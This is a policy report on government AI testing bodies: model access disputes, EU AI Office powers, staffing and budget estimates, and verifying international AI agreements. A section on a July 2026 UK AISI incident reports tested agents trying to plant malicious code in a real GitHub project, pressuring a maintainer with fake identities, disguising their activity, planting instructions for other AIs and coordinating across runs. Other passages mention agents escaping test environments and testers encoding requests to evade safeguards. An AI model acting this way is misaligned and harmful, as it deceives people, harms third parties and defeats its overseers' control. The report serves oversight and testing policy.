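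Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share their new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said that the US wanted to secure its own systems before partners got the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). A British official confirmed the report the next day. Anthropic appeared to have complied, while OpenAI declined to comment.

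On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that UK AISI regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind after the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied behind the scenes. The reversal allowed the companies to share models early again without running afoul of the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026), but it did not require them to.

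Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two press reports on 24 September and 11 October. Counting from the release of Mythos 5.1, the disruption lasted 40 days. Either period is long enough to matter, because testers usually need access to test a model before launch. By 11 October, the three models launched on 22 September had been on the market for 19 days.

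Commentators drew different lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute expected more episodes of this kind because the US government increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. McBride called any British strategy that relies on UK AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

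If McBride is right, compulsory testing would solve only part of the problem. A British law could bind a reluctant company that wants to do business in Britain, but it could not make the US government allow an export. A company caught between the two governments might keep the model out of Britain. The law would help more with another weakness of voluntary access. According to Wählisch, an institute that criticises a company too forcefully may lose its cooperation.

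Consent has the advantage that it got UK AISI early access and unfiltered versions without a legal fight over what the company had to provide. By contrast, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, needed months of talks before it could begin testing Mythos 5 in September, and it still had no access to Mythos 5.1. The US also relies on a voluntary testing framework. The White House finalised it in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore could not see what access companies had agreed to give.

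### What the EU AI Office can compel

During the first year of the EU's rules for general-purpose models, the Commission could not investigate companies, order them to take corrective measures or fine them (Tech Policy Press, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026.

| Power under the AI Act | Reported use by late November 2026 |
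|---|---|
| Request documents and information (Article 91) | First requests on 24 August, then questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents |
| Evaluate a model and require access to it (Article 92) | None |
| Require corrective measures, up to withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | None, though a Commission spokesman publicly raised the possibility |
| Fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Article 101) | None |

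The first two powers are meant to work in sequence. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the company complies, or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It may ask for access through a programming interface or by other technical means, including source code, so its formal powers extend well beyond the public interface. A further regulation, in force since 10 August, covers the technical means by which companies must grant access and how the Commission selects independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

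In practice, the Commission has started by requesting information from providers by letter. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the first letters were titled "Simple request for information". Companies with systemic-risk models also got questions about their duties under Article 55, which include evaluation. The Commission did not write to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The Star described the requests as a preliminary step that may lead to formal investigations.

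The EU AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The Office wrote to the companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Under a voluntary arrangement, the companies could have decided for themselves when they had disclosed enough.

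Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, as quoted in KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The reach of these powers is less certain. The Act covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The summer's incidents happened while companies were testing their models, which may be one reason lawyers dispute whether the Act applies. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend to models that break out of controlled tests. The EU may also have had no legal basis to act on Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic at first offered it only to US organisations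 and there were no EU sales to restrict.

Another difficulty is that the Commission may not know before release that a model exists and is worth examining. It can evaluate models at that stage, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), but the company's Model Report is not due until release. Insiders could fill some of this gap. According to the European Commission, the AI Office has opened a secure channel through which people who work with providers can report possible violations.

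### Open-weight models as a fallback

Testing an open-weight model requires no permission. Testers can download it, remove its refusals, retrain it and study its internals, which gives them the first three levels of access. They may still lack the fourth, because a developer can publish the parameters without releasing the training data.

How well this applies to closed models depends on how far open models lag behind them. UK AISI measured the lag for cyber skills in 2026. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks and ten runs at the 32-step simulated attack, which it estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the long attack, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI concluded from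 these comparisons that leading open-weight models trail the closed frontier by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

The estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the test, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. On the long attack, it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4-Pro and had not been among the leaders in cyber skills. UK AISI treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly overstated the lag. The result covers only cyber skills, not other areas such as biology.

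For a country without access to closed models, open ones are a good way to train staff and develop tests. They also show what attackers can already run on their own computers. But testing an open model can't reveal a sudden jump in what the most advanced closed models can do. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest gains in cyber ability UK AISI had ever seen. A country that tested only the open model GLM-5.2 that summer would have measured roughly what closed models could do before those gains.

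Testers can sometimes examine an open-weight model before its parameters are public. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre (then CAISI, now CAISSI) tested it together. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it performed well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. It was still the best open-weight model so far, and its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Such findings can change the most before the parameters are published, but testers get their fullest access to an open-weight model only after publication.

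### From a finding to a decision

Testing bodies usually send what they find to the developer. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, said the companies "try to fix it, report something back to us", according to News Times. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute found dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests.

The companies have described some of the repairs. In September 2025 OpenAI wrote that the US centre had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of that computer, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Anthropic reported in the same month that government testers had evaded its safeguards by encoding harmful exchanges. It said it had redesigned the safeguards instead of fixing only that flaw. Both accounts come from the companies, which have little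 reason to publicise findings they ignored.

Cases in which an outside test clearly changed a release are harder to find. The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, but the available accounts do not tie the request to a particular test result. Before Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched, the US government, UK AISI and other outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking the models, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many kinds of request. The US government still restricted the models within days of the launch. Companies have sometimes acted on their own tests, as several did in 2025 when they added safeguards against biological misuse.

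Wählisch complains that companies can cite government testing in their model reports without disclosing what the testers found, how the company responded or whether the testers thought the response was adequate. Readers who see that UK AISI tested a model may assume the model passed, but UK AISI cannot require changes or delay a release.

Germany has yet to decide how its own institute will deal with this. Its National Security Council agreed in June 2026 to create the institute. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants a research body that focuses on the threats frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty and stays out of regulation. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence favour a wider remit that also covers privacy, ethics, and the use of AI in employment, health care and law enforcement.

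Wählisch thinks either version could produce impressive research that changes nothing. The government would have to specify who can demand corrective action, when the institute must bring in the national cybersecurity office, the Federal Network Agency or the EU AI Office, and when to inform the public.

Bitkom's narrow version is easier to defend in Germany than it would be in Britain, because the EU AI Office already has powers that a German institute would lack. The institute could do the testing and pass serious findings to the Office, but only if its access agreements allowed it to share them. A company could prevent this by granting access only on condition that the results stay confidential, and widening the institute's remit would not solve that problem.

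Research on treaties in other fields also suggests that enforcement matters. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) reviews 224 studies. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Most others did not, and some did harm. Of the features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed potential to improve treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, maritime affairs and security.

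This evidence for enforcement is weaker than it may seem. Governments choose which treaties to join and where to accept penalties, so a treaty with enforcement may do well because its members already meant to comply. Hoffman and colleagues also found that treaties work more through social pressure and shared norms than through long legal processes, which favours softer bodies such as the Network. Finally, treaties mainly bind states, while the AI Act binds companies directly, so the evidence is more relevant to agreements between states, such as the one behind the World AI Cooperation Organization.

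## What people, computing and security does a testing body need, and what does it cost?

A government can do little with access to a model unless it has people who can test it. In June 2023 the British department responsible for AI had one AI researcher. By May 2024 UK AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and by December 2025 it had tested more than 30 of the world's most advanced models. Most countries should expect to take longer, because Britain started with £100 million in funding and a large community of AI researchers in London.

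### The working parts

The table lists what a testing body needs. The times for the first 30 researchers, the software and the test tasks come from UK AISI's experience, and the other entries are estimates.

| Part | What it is for | Time to build | How scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning engineers | Running models, building agents, elicitation | About a year for the first 30 | Very scarce, because AI companies want the same people |
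| Specialists in cyber security, biology and other fields | Choosing realistic tasks and judging the results | Months, or less if partners lend them | Very scarce if they also need security clearance |
| Test software | Running, scoring and recording tests | Two years from nothing, months for a body that adopts existing tools | Free to download |
| Private test tasks | Measuring dangerous skills without leaking the answers | Thousands of staff hours | Scarce, and they wear out |
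| Computing | Running the models under test | Weeks to rent | Mostly a question of money |
| Secure rooms and networks, cleared staff | Protecting secrets and containing agents | Months | Scarcest in countries without a large security service |

A testing body first needs engineers who can run the models and notice when a low score comes from a bad prompt. It also needs subject experts. A virologist, for example, would notice that a model's fluent answer about growing a virus leaves out the step at which most real attempts fail, which an engineer may miss. UK AISI found some of this expertise outside government. In early 2024, its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* listed partnerships with 22 organisations, along with two dozen researchers who had over 165 years of combined experience, or about seven years each.

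Staff who handle state secrets or instructions for making weapons usually need security clearance. Vetting can take months, and rules on nationality or residence exclude many foreign researchers. This is a problem for an institute that recruits "from across the world", as AISI says it does. A body can reduce the problem by keeping secret work in a small cleared team and letting everyone else work on software, statistics and less sensitive tests.

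Hiring rules can also constrain a testing body. A bill in the US House of Representatives would cap the number of "critical technical experts" at the US centre. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed removing the cap but withdrew the amendment, acknowledging that the right number was not yet clear, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

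### Free software and expensive tests

A new testing body no longer has to write its own software. In May 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, a free toolkit that runs multi-step tests on AI models, scores them and keeps detailed logs. A companion library, Inspect Evals, holds more than 200 ready-made tests. In June 2026 the institute added its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of the infrastructure, with links to the code it can share.

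The Playbook divides the work into five layers. "Evaluate" is the test framework. "Isolate" runs agents in sandboxes, closed environments that limit which systems and data the agents can reach. "Connect" sits between researchers and the companies whose models they use, recording every call and controlling the cost. "Run" gives researchers their machines, data and computing, and "Scale" lets them host the largest open-weight models on supercomputers.

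UK AISI spent two years building all this. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, tried Inspect for three months and then dropped its own framework, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR has built its testing platform on top of Inspect. Both examples come from UK AISI's announcement, which was unlikely to include dissatisfied users, but they suggest that adopting the tools saves at least months of work.

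Volunteers help maintain Inspect Evals, a public library of AI tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) describes how the library's maintainers periodically organise groups of volunteers to add published benchmarks. The maintainers look for tests from credible groups that are still hard for frontier models and reveal differences between them. This keeps a public library current at low cost, but it can't supply the private tests of hacking or biology that a government needs most.

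Private tests take a lot of work to build, and the hard ones no longer last long, so a testing body has to budget for replacements every year. UK AISI spent thousands of staff hours on its first test sets. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that in December 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest cyber range (a simulated network for hacking exercises) the institute had built. If such a range took 5,000 hours to build, it would take one person about three years and cost roughly $750,000 at $250,000 a year.

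### Why cheap tests mislead

A testing body's computing budget covers fees to developers for each use of their closed models, and chips that it rents or buys to run open-weight models itself. Both costs grow with the length of the task, because an agent that works for hours generates far more text than a chatbot answering one question.

Stopping a test run early saves money but can hide dangerous capabilities. UK AISI found that raising an agent's computing limit changed its measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve and how fast frontier AI appeared to advance. The institute warned in July 2026 that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). An underfunded testing body could therefore declare a dangerous model safe because it couldn't afford to let the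 agent finish.

Better planning saves some of the money. UK AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that keeps running a test where the result is uncertain and stops once the estimate is precise enough. It saves most on tasks that a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails, but it can't save much on a single attack simulation that needs hours of computing per attempt.

### The UK testing incident of July 2026

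A testing body also needs to contain the agents it tests, and even a well-funded one can get this wrong. The incident at UK AISI mentioned earlier began as a routine comparison of a new cyber range with an existing one. Staff had switched off the developers' cyber filters and left internet access open so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would.

According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the unsanctioned behaviour took place from Saturday 25 July to Tuesday 28 July. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers, submitted a change containing the code and invented several identities to press a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier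 activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new identity.

The agent also sent messages and files to real people through a file-transfer service to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the contents. One recipient grew suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment. The agent also tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with others working on the same exercise, along with directions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these.

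On Tuesday morning the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But this was up to three days after the first unsanctioned action, because nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

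Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35. These figures are a poor guide to how often the models would do so elsewhere, because most of the actions belonged to one connected sequence and some agents built on what others had left behind.

There were several causes. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it had no solution within the rules. Agents also overstepped in some runs with the correct instructions, so this can't be the whole explanation. Staff had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because they had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. Staff had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider it soon enough as models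 improved. UK AISI could not establish when the agent understood that its actions were real.

In July the agents used the internet connection that staff had given them, and none broke out of the sandbox. UK AISI had already studied the risk of escape, publishing a benchmark for sandbox escapes in March and reporting in April that an agent in its sandbox had identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it.

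The investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI says several cases came close and that avoiding harm depended on people being alert. Most of the public information comes from AISI. The government did not make its staff available to Scientific American for comment. AISI said it planned to have METR carry out an independent review.

### The pause and what safe testing adds to the bill

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, about nine weeks after the alert, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced that AISI could resume most evaluation activity. Several AISI teams had worked on the changes with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and further work remained.

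The institute said it had made the three changes it promised. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default. Monitoring now follows an evaluation as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task. The institute also reconsidered how it designs tests, on the assumption that a capable model may try to exceed its instructions, and now checks beforehand that an agent can solve the task in the intended way.

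The pause overlapped with the September dispute over access to American models. Even if Anthropic had shared Mythos 5.1 before releasing it on 1 September, UK AISI would probably have had to leave out its riskiest cyber tests. A security failure can therefore prevent a testing body from getting a result before release, just as a company's refusal can.

The incident also led to a new test. In late September UK AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unsanctioned attacks on software that others rely on more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's own test, described above, had found that the model never went beyond its permitted target. Both results can be right because the tests used different situations, but a government that relied on OpenAI's figure would have missed the problem.

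Other governments have begun to publish guidance on secure testing. Australia's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, to give the agent limited permissions and passwords that expire quickly, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards, so adding "do not contact real people" to the instructions in July would not have been enough.

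Most of these measures require staff time. Watching agents around the clock is the easiest to price. A week has 168 hours, and after holidays and training one person covers about 35 of them, so keeping one seat filled takes about five people. At $250,000 each, that comes to $1.25 million a year. Software can do much of the watching, but someone still has to be available to respond to alarms at any hour. A body that can't afford this could run risky tests only while staff are at work, which would slow long evaluations considerably.

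### What governments spend now

National figures are hard to compare because some cover a whole office and others only a testing team, and several institutes are part of larger organisations that pay some of their costs. A dash in the table means the figure is missing, not zero.

| Body | Money | Staff | What to bear in mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | About £66 million a year in 2025, plus an extra £120 million announced in October 2026 | More than 100 technical staff in 2025 | Also funds and conducts research |
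| EU AI Office | — | More than 125 in 2025 | Covers regulation, research and innovation policy as well as safety |
| Japan | — | — | Part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency |
| Korea | — | — | Part of ETRI, a state research institute |
| Singapore | S$50 million for its host, the Digital Trust Centre, announced in 2022 | — | The centre became the national AI safety institute in 2024 |
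| Canada | C$50 million over five years, announced in 2024 | — | C$10 million a year on average |
| Kenya | — | — | Member of the Network |
| Germany | — | — | Institute planned, remit undecided |
| US centre | Up to $10 million for fiscal 2026 | — | A House bill would allow $20 million a year |

HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced the extra £120 million for UK AISI, about $161 million according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The annual increase depends on how many years the money covers. Over four years, for example, it would add £30 million a year, equal to nearly half the 2025 budget.

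The same package includes £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will give the lab up to £200 million in credits for their models. The lab is not a testing body, but the size of the credits suggests how much heavy use of frontier models can cost at list prices.

The American figure is small for a country whose companies build most of the leading models. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew that amendment too, saying nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supported a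 higher amount but wanted to settle it later, according to Roll Call.

The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST, the centre's parent agency, for the fiscal year that began on 1 October. Its summary recommends $81.06 billion for all the departments and agencies in the bill and doesn't list the centre separately. The recommendation provides no money until both chambers pass the bill and the president signs it. The firmest figure for the centre is therefore still the $10 million for 2026.

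### The price of one evaluation

Few published sources give the cost of a single evaluation, and the figures vary widely. At the low end, the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a 2025 academic project, ran agents 21,730 times across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or less than $2 a run. The tasks included coding, web browsing and customer service, and most were much shorter than an attack on a company network.

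Human baselines cost more than AI agents' runs. For RE-Bench, a 2024 test of AI research skills, METR had 61 experts make 71 attempts of eight hours each. It paid the experts about $1,855 per attempt, while an AI agent's run of the same length cost about $123. At that rate, the 71 attempts would come to about $132,000, not counting the staff who recruited the experts and checked their work. But a testing body can reuse a baseline for every later model until the test becomes too easy to tell models apart.

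An uplift study needs many more people. Suppose 100 novices work with a model and another 100 without it, for 40 hours each at $50 an hour. Their pay comes to $400,000. Recruiting them and grading their work might add $100,000, and a biology study in a real laboratory would cost far more. Unlike a baseline, an uplift study also has to be repeated, at least in part, when a much better model appears, because half the novices worked with the old one.

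In 2025 the EU AI Office offered about €9 million in contracts for outside technical help with AI safety, including evaluations of chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. At the rate used here, this would pay for about 40 specialists for one year, which is enough to supplement a testing team but not to replace one.

### An illustrative budget for three sizes of body

The next table estimates annual budgets for a small body with 12 staff, a medium one with 40 and a leading one with 200. The small body tests four models a year for one kind of danger. The medium one tests ten models for four kinds, and the leading one tests 20 models for six.

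All prices here are assumptions. Each member of staff costs $250,000, including pension, taxes and office space. Testing one model for one danger costs $90,000, of which $30,000 pays for 300 scored runs at $100 each and $60,000 pays for trial runs and elicitation. A server with eight AI chips rents for $210,000 a year, and the three bodies rent 1, 8 and 60 servers respectively. They also commission 1, 4 and 12 human baselines at $132,000 each, and the two larger bodies conduct 1 and 6 uplift studies at $500,000 each.

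| Annual cost, in millions of dollars | Small | Medium | Leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3.0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| Running the models under test | 0.4 | 3.6 | 10.8 |
| Servers for open-weight models and research | 0.2 | 1.7 | 12.6 |
| Human baselines and uplift studies | 0.1 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Monitoring, secure rooms and networks | 0.3 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| New tests from outside specialists | 0.3 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
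| **Total** | **4.3** | **20.8** | **98.0** |

The security budget line pays for one monitoring seat, staffed around the clock, at the medium body and three at the leading one. The people who fill these seats are in addition to the bodies' 40 and 200 staff. The small body has no monitoring seat because one would cost more than a quarter of its budget. Without one, it should leave dangerous agent tests to others or run them only under direct supervision.

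On these assumptions, the US centre's $10 million would pay for the medium body's 40 staff but nothing else. The $20 million in the House bill would almost cover the medium body, and Obernolte's $100 million would cover the leading one. UK AISI's 2025 budget, about $89 million at the October exchange rate, was close to the leading body's.

At a salary of $100,000 per person, which may be realistic in countries with lower wages, the medium body's staff would cost $4 million instead of $10 million. Its bills for models and chips would stay the same, because developers and cloud companies charge similar prices everywhere. Computing would therefore take up a much larger share of the budget, and cheap staff would not make up for a shortage of computing.

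The $100 cost per run is the least certain figure. If longer tasks raised it to $1,000, the medium body would need about $53 million a year and the leading one about $195 million. Cheaper models could lower it, although testers may spend the savings on longer runs to match what attackers can afford. A budget fixed at $20 million until 2032 would not rise with the cost per run, so a centre with permanent staff would probably have to cut the number or length of its tests first.

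## How could states check each other's compliance with an AI agreement?

The testing bodies described so far examine models that a developer gives them or that anyone can download. This does little to check a rival state's compliance, because that state would show others only the models it wanted them to see. The British and American centres' tests of Kimi K3 in July measured what that model could do, but could not show what Moonshot AI was training next. If two governments promise each other not to train certain models in secret, each will want evidence about the other's chips, data centres and staff.

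### Where the US-China talks stand

The United States and China have no such agreement, but in September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

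Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for cooperation on safety and Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that Bessent said the next day that the two had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That same week, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

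These commitments give verifiers little to check. An incident channel carries only what the sender chooses to report. The military promise is more specific, but an outsider watching an attack can't tell whether a person or a program chose the target. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, rates rules for AI-enabled weapons among the hardest to verify, even after five years of serious effort.

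A promise about training is easier to check. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) imagines that the US and China agree to declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let each other monitor it. Neither government has proposed this, but it is a useful example because it would not limit either country's progress and would still require most of the verification methods researchers have suggested.

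### How much training a site could do

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes, or FLOP. This is a crude measure of danger, but regulators can estimate it before the run starts. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained.

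An inspector can estimate how much training a site could do by multiplying four numbers: the chips, the operations each can perform per second, the share of that capacity in use, and the time in seconds. Take a site with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, which is about the speed of Nvidia's H100. If the site uses 40% of that capacity for 30 days, the sum is:

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^25 operations

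This is just above 10^25 operations, the amount of training computation above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The site could therefore train a model in the EU's strictest category in a month. The estimate doesn't show that it did, because it could have used the same chips that month to answer customers' questions.

The next table applies the same assumptions to smaller sites. It also includes 10^24 operations, the limit in a draft treaty by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. The draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above that limit and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10^22.

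| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Time to reach 10^24 | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | 50 years |

The last row helps explain why MIRI's draft would ban keeping more than 16 such chips together outside a monitored site. Sixteen chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take five years to reach the draft's limit.

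Undeclared chips can make the estimate useless. Suppose a state declares 10,000 chips and hides another 5,000 at a separate site. The hidden chips would perform 10^25 operations in 58 days, and the declared site's records would still be accurate.

Better algorithms cause a different problem by reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability. Suppose the amount falls by two-thirds every year. After two years, a model that now takes 10^25 operations would take about 1.1 × 10^24, which 1,000 chips could perform in a month. Negotiators could lower the threshold to match, but inspectors would then have far more sites to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW.

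### Eight methods and their readiness

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from RAND and partner institutions, divides the verifier's job into checking that declared work follows the rules and checking that no undeclared work exists. The methods in the table mostly help with one or the other.

| Method | What it would show | What else the inspector would learn | Readiness in late 2026 |
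|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip registers | Who holds which chips, and where | The size and location of a country's computing | Export paperwork exists, but an international register is only proposed |
| Satellite images and energy data | Large data centres and their rough power use | Little from images, but power records expose other customers too | In use for large sites |
| Data-centre inspection | Whether the declared chips are there | Layout, equipment and security arrangements | Possible now |
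| Signed records from chips | Which model and code a chip ran | Little, if the inspector gets only fingerprints of the data | Some chips have the basic features, but the full system is only proposed |
| Monitoring of network traffic | Whether declared work explains the data going in and out | Fingerprints of the traffic | A design and a software simulation |
| Re-running parts of a training job | Whether the declared run happened as described | The model, data and code, unless a trusted facility does the work | Research stage |
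| Tests in a shared facility | Whether a model meets an agreed rule | Only the result, if the facility is secure | Only proposed |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Hidden sites and false records | Whatever the source knows | Ready to set up |

### Finding the chips

Under a register, each state would declare its AI chips and where it keeps them, and the other side would compare the list with production figures. This is practical for new chips because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Belfield notes that many steps in this chain have one to three suppliers, while each item on the international control list for nuclear technology has between 6 and 59.

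Existing chips are harder to register. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for, enough for a hundred sites of 10,000 chips. The register would also become less reliable as China makes more of its own chips, because inspectors would then need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's records.

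A register records where a chip should be, so someone has to check that it is there. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes a new method in which servers at known locations send a chip a message and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds can be at most 500 km from the server. Delaying the reply could make a chip appear farther away, but it could appear nearer only if someone had copied its secret key to another device.

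Satellites can find large data centres without the other state's permission. A facility with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 MW of heat, so its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square metres. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel. A facility with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container. In one test cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, a program searching satellite images for data centres found every site above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They caution that the 10 MW threshold rests on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better.

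Electricity records can help locate a site that draws the same heavy load day and night. But the inspector needs the power company's cooperation, and some factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar loads. A state can also disguise a site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although hiding one at the upper end of that range would be difficult.

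### Checking what known chips are doing

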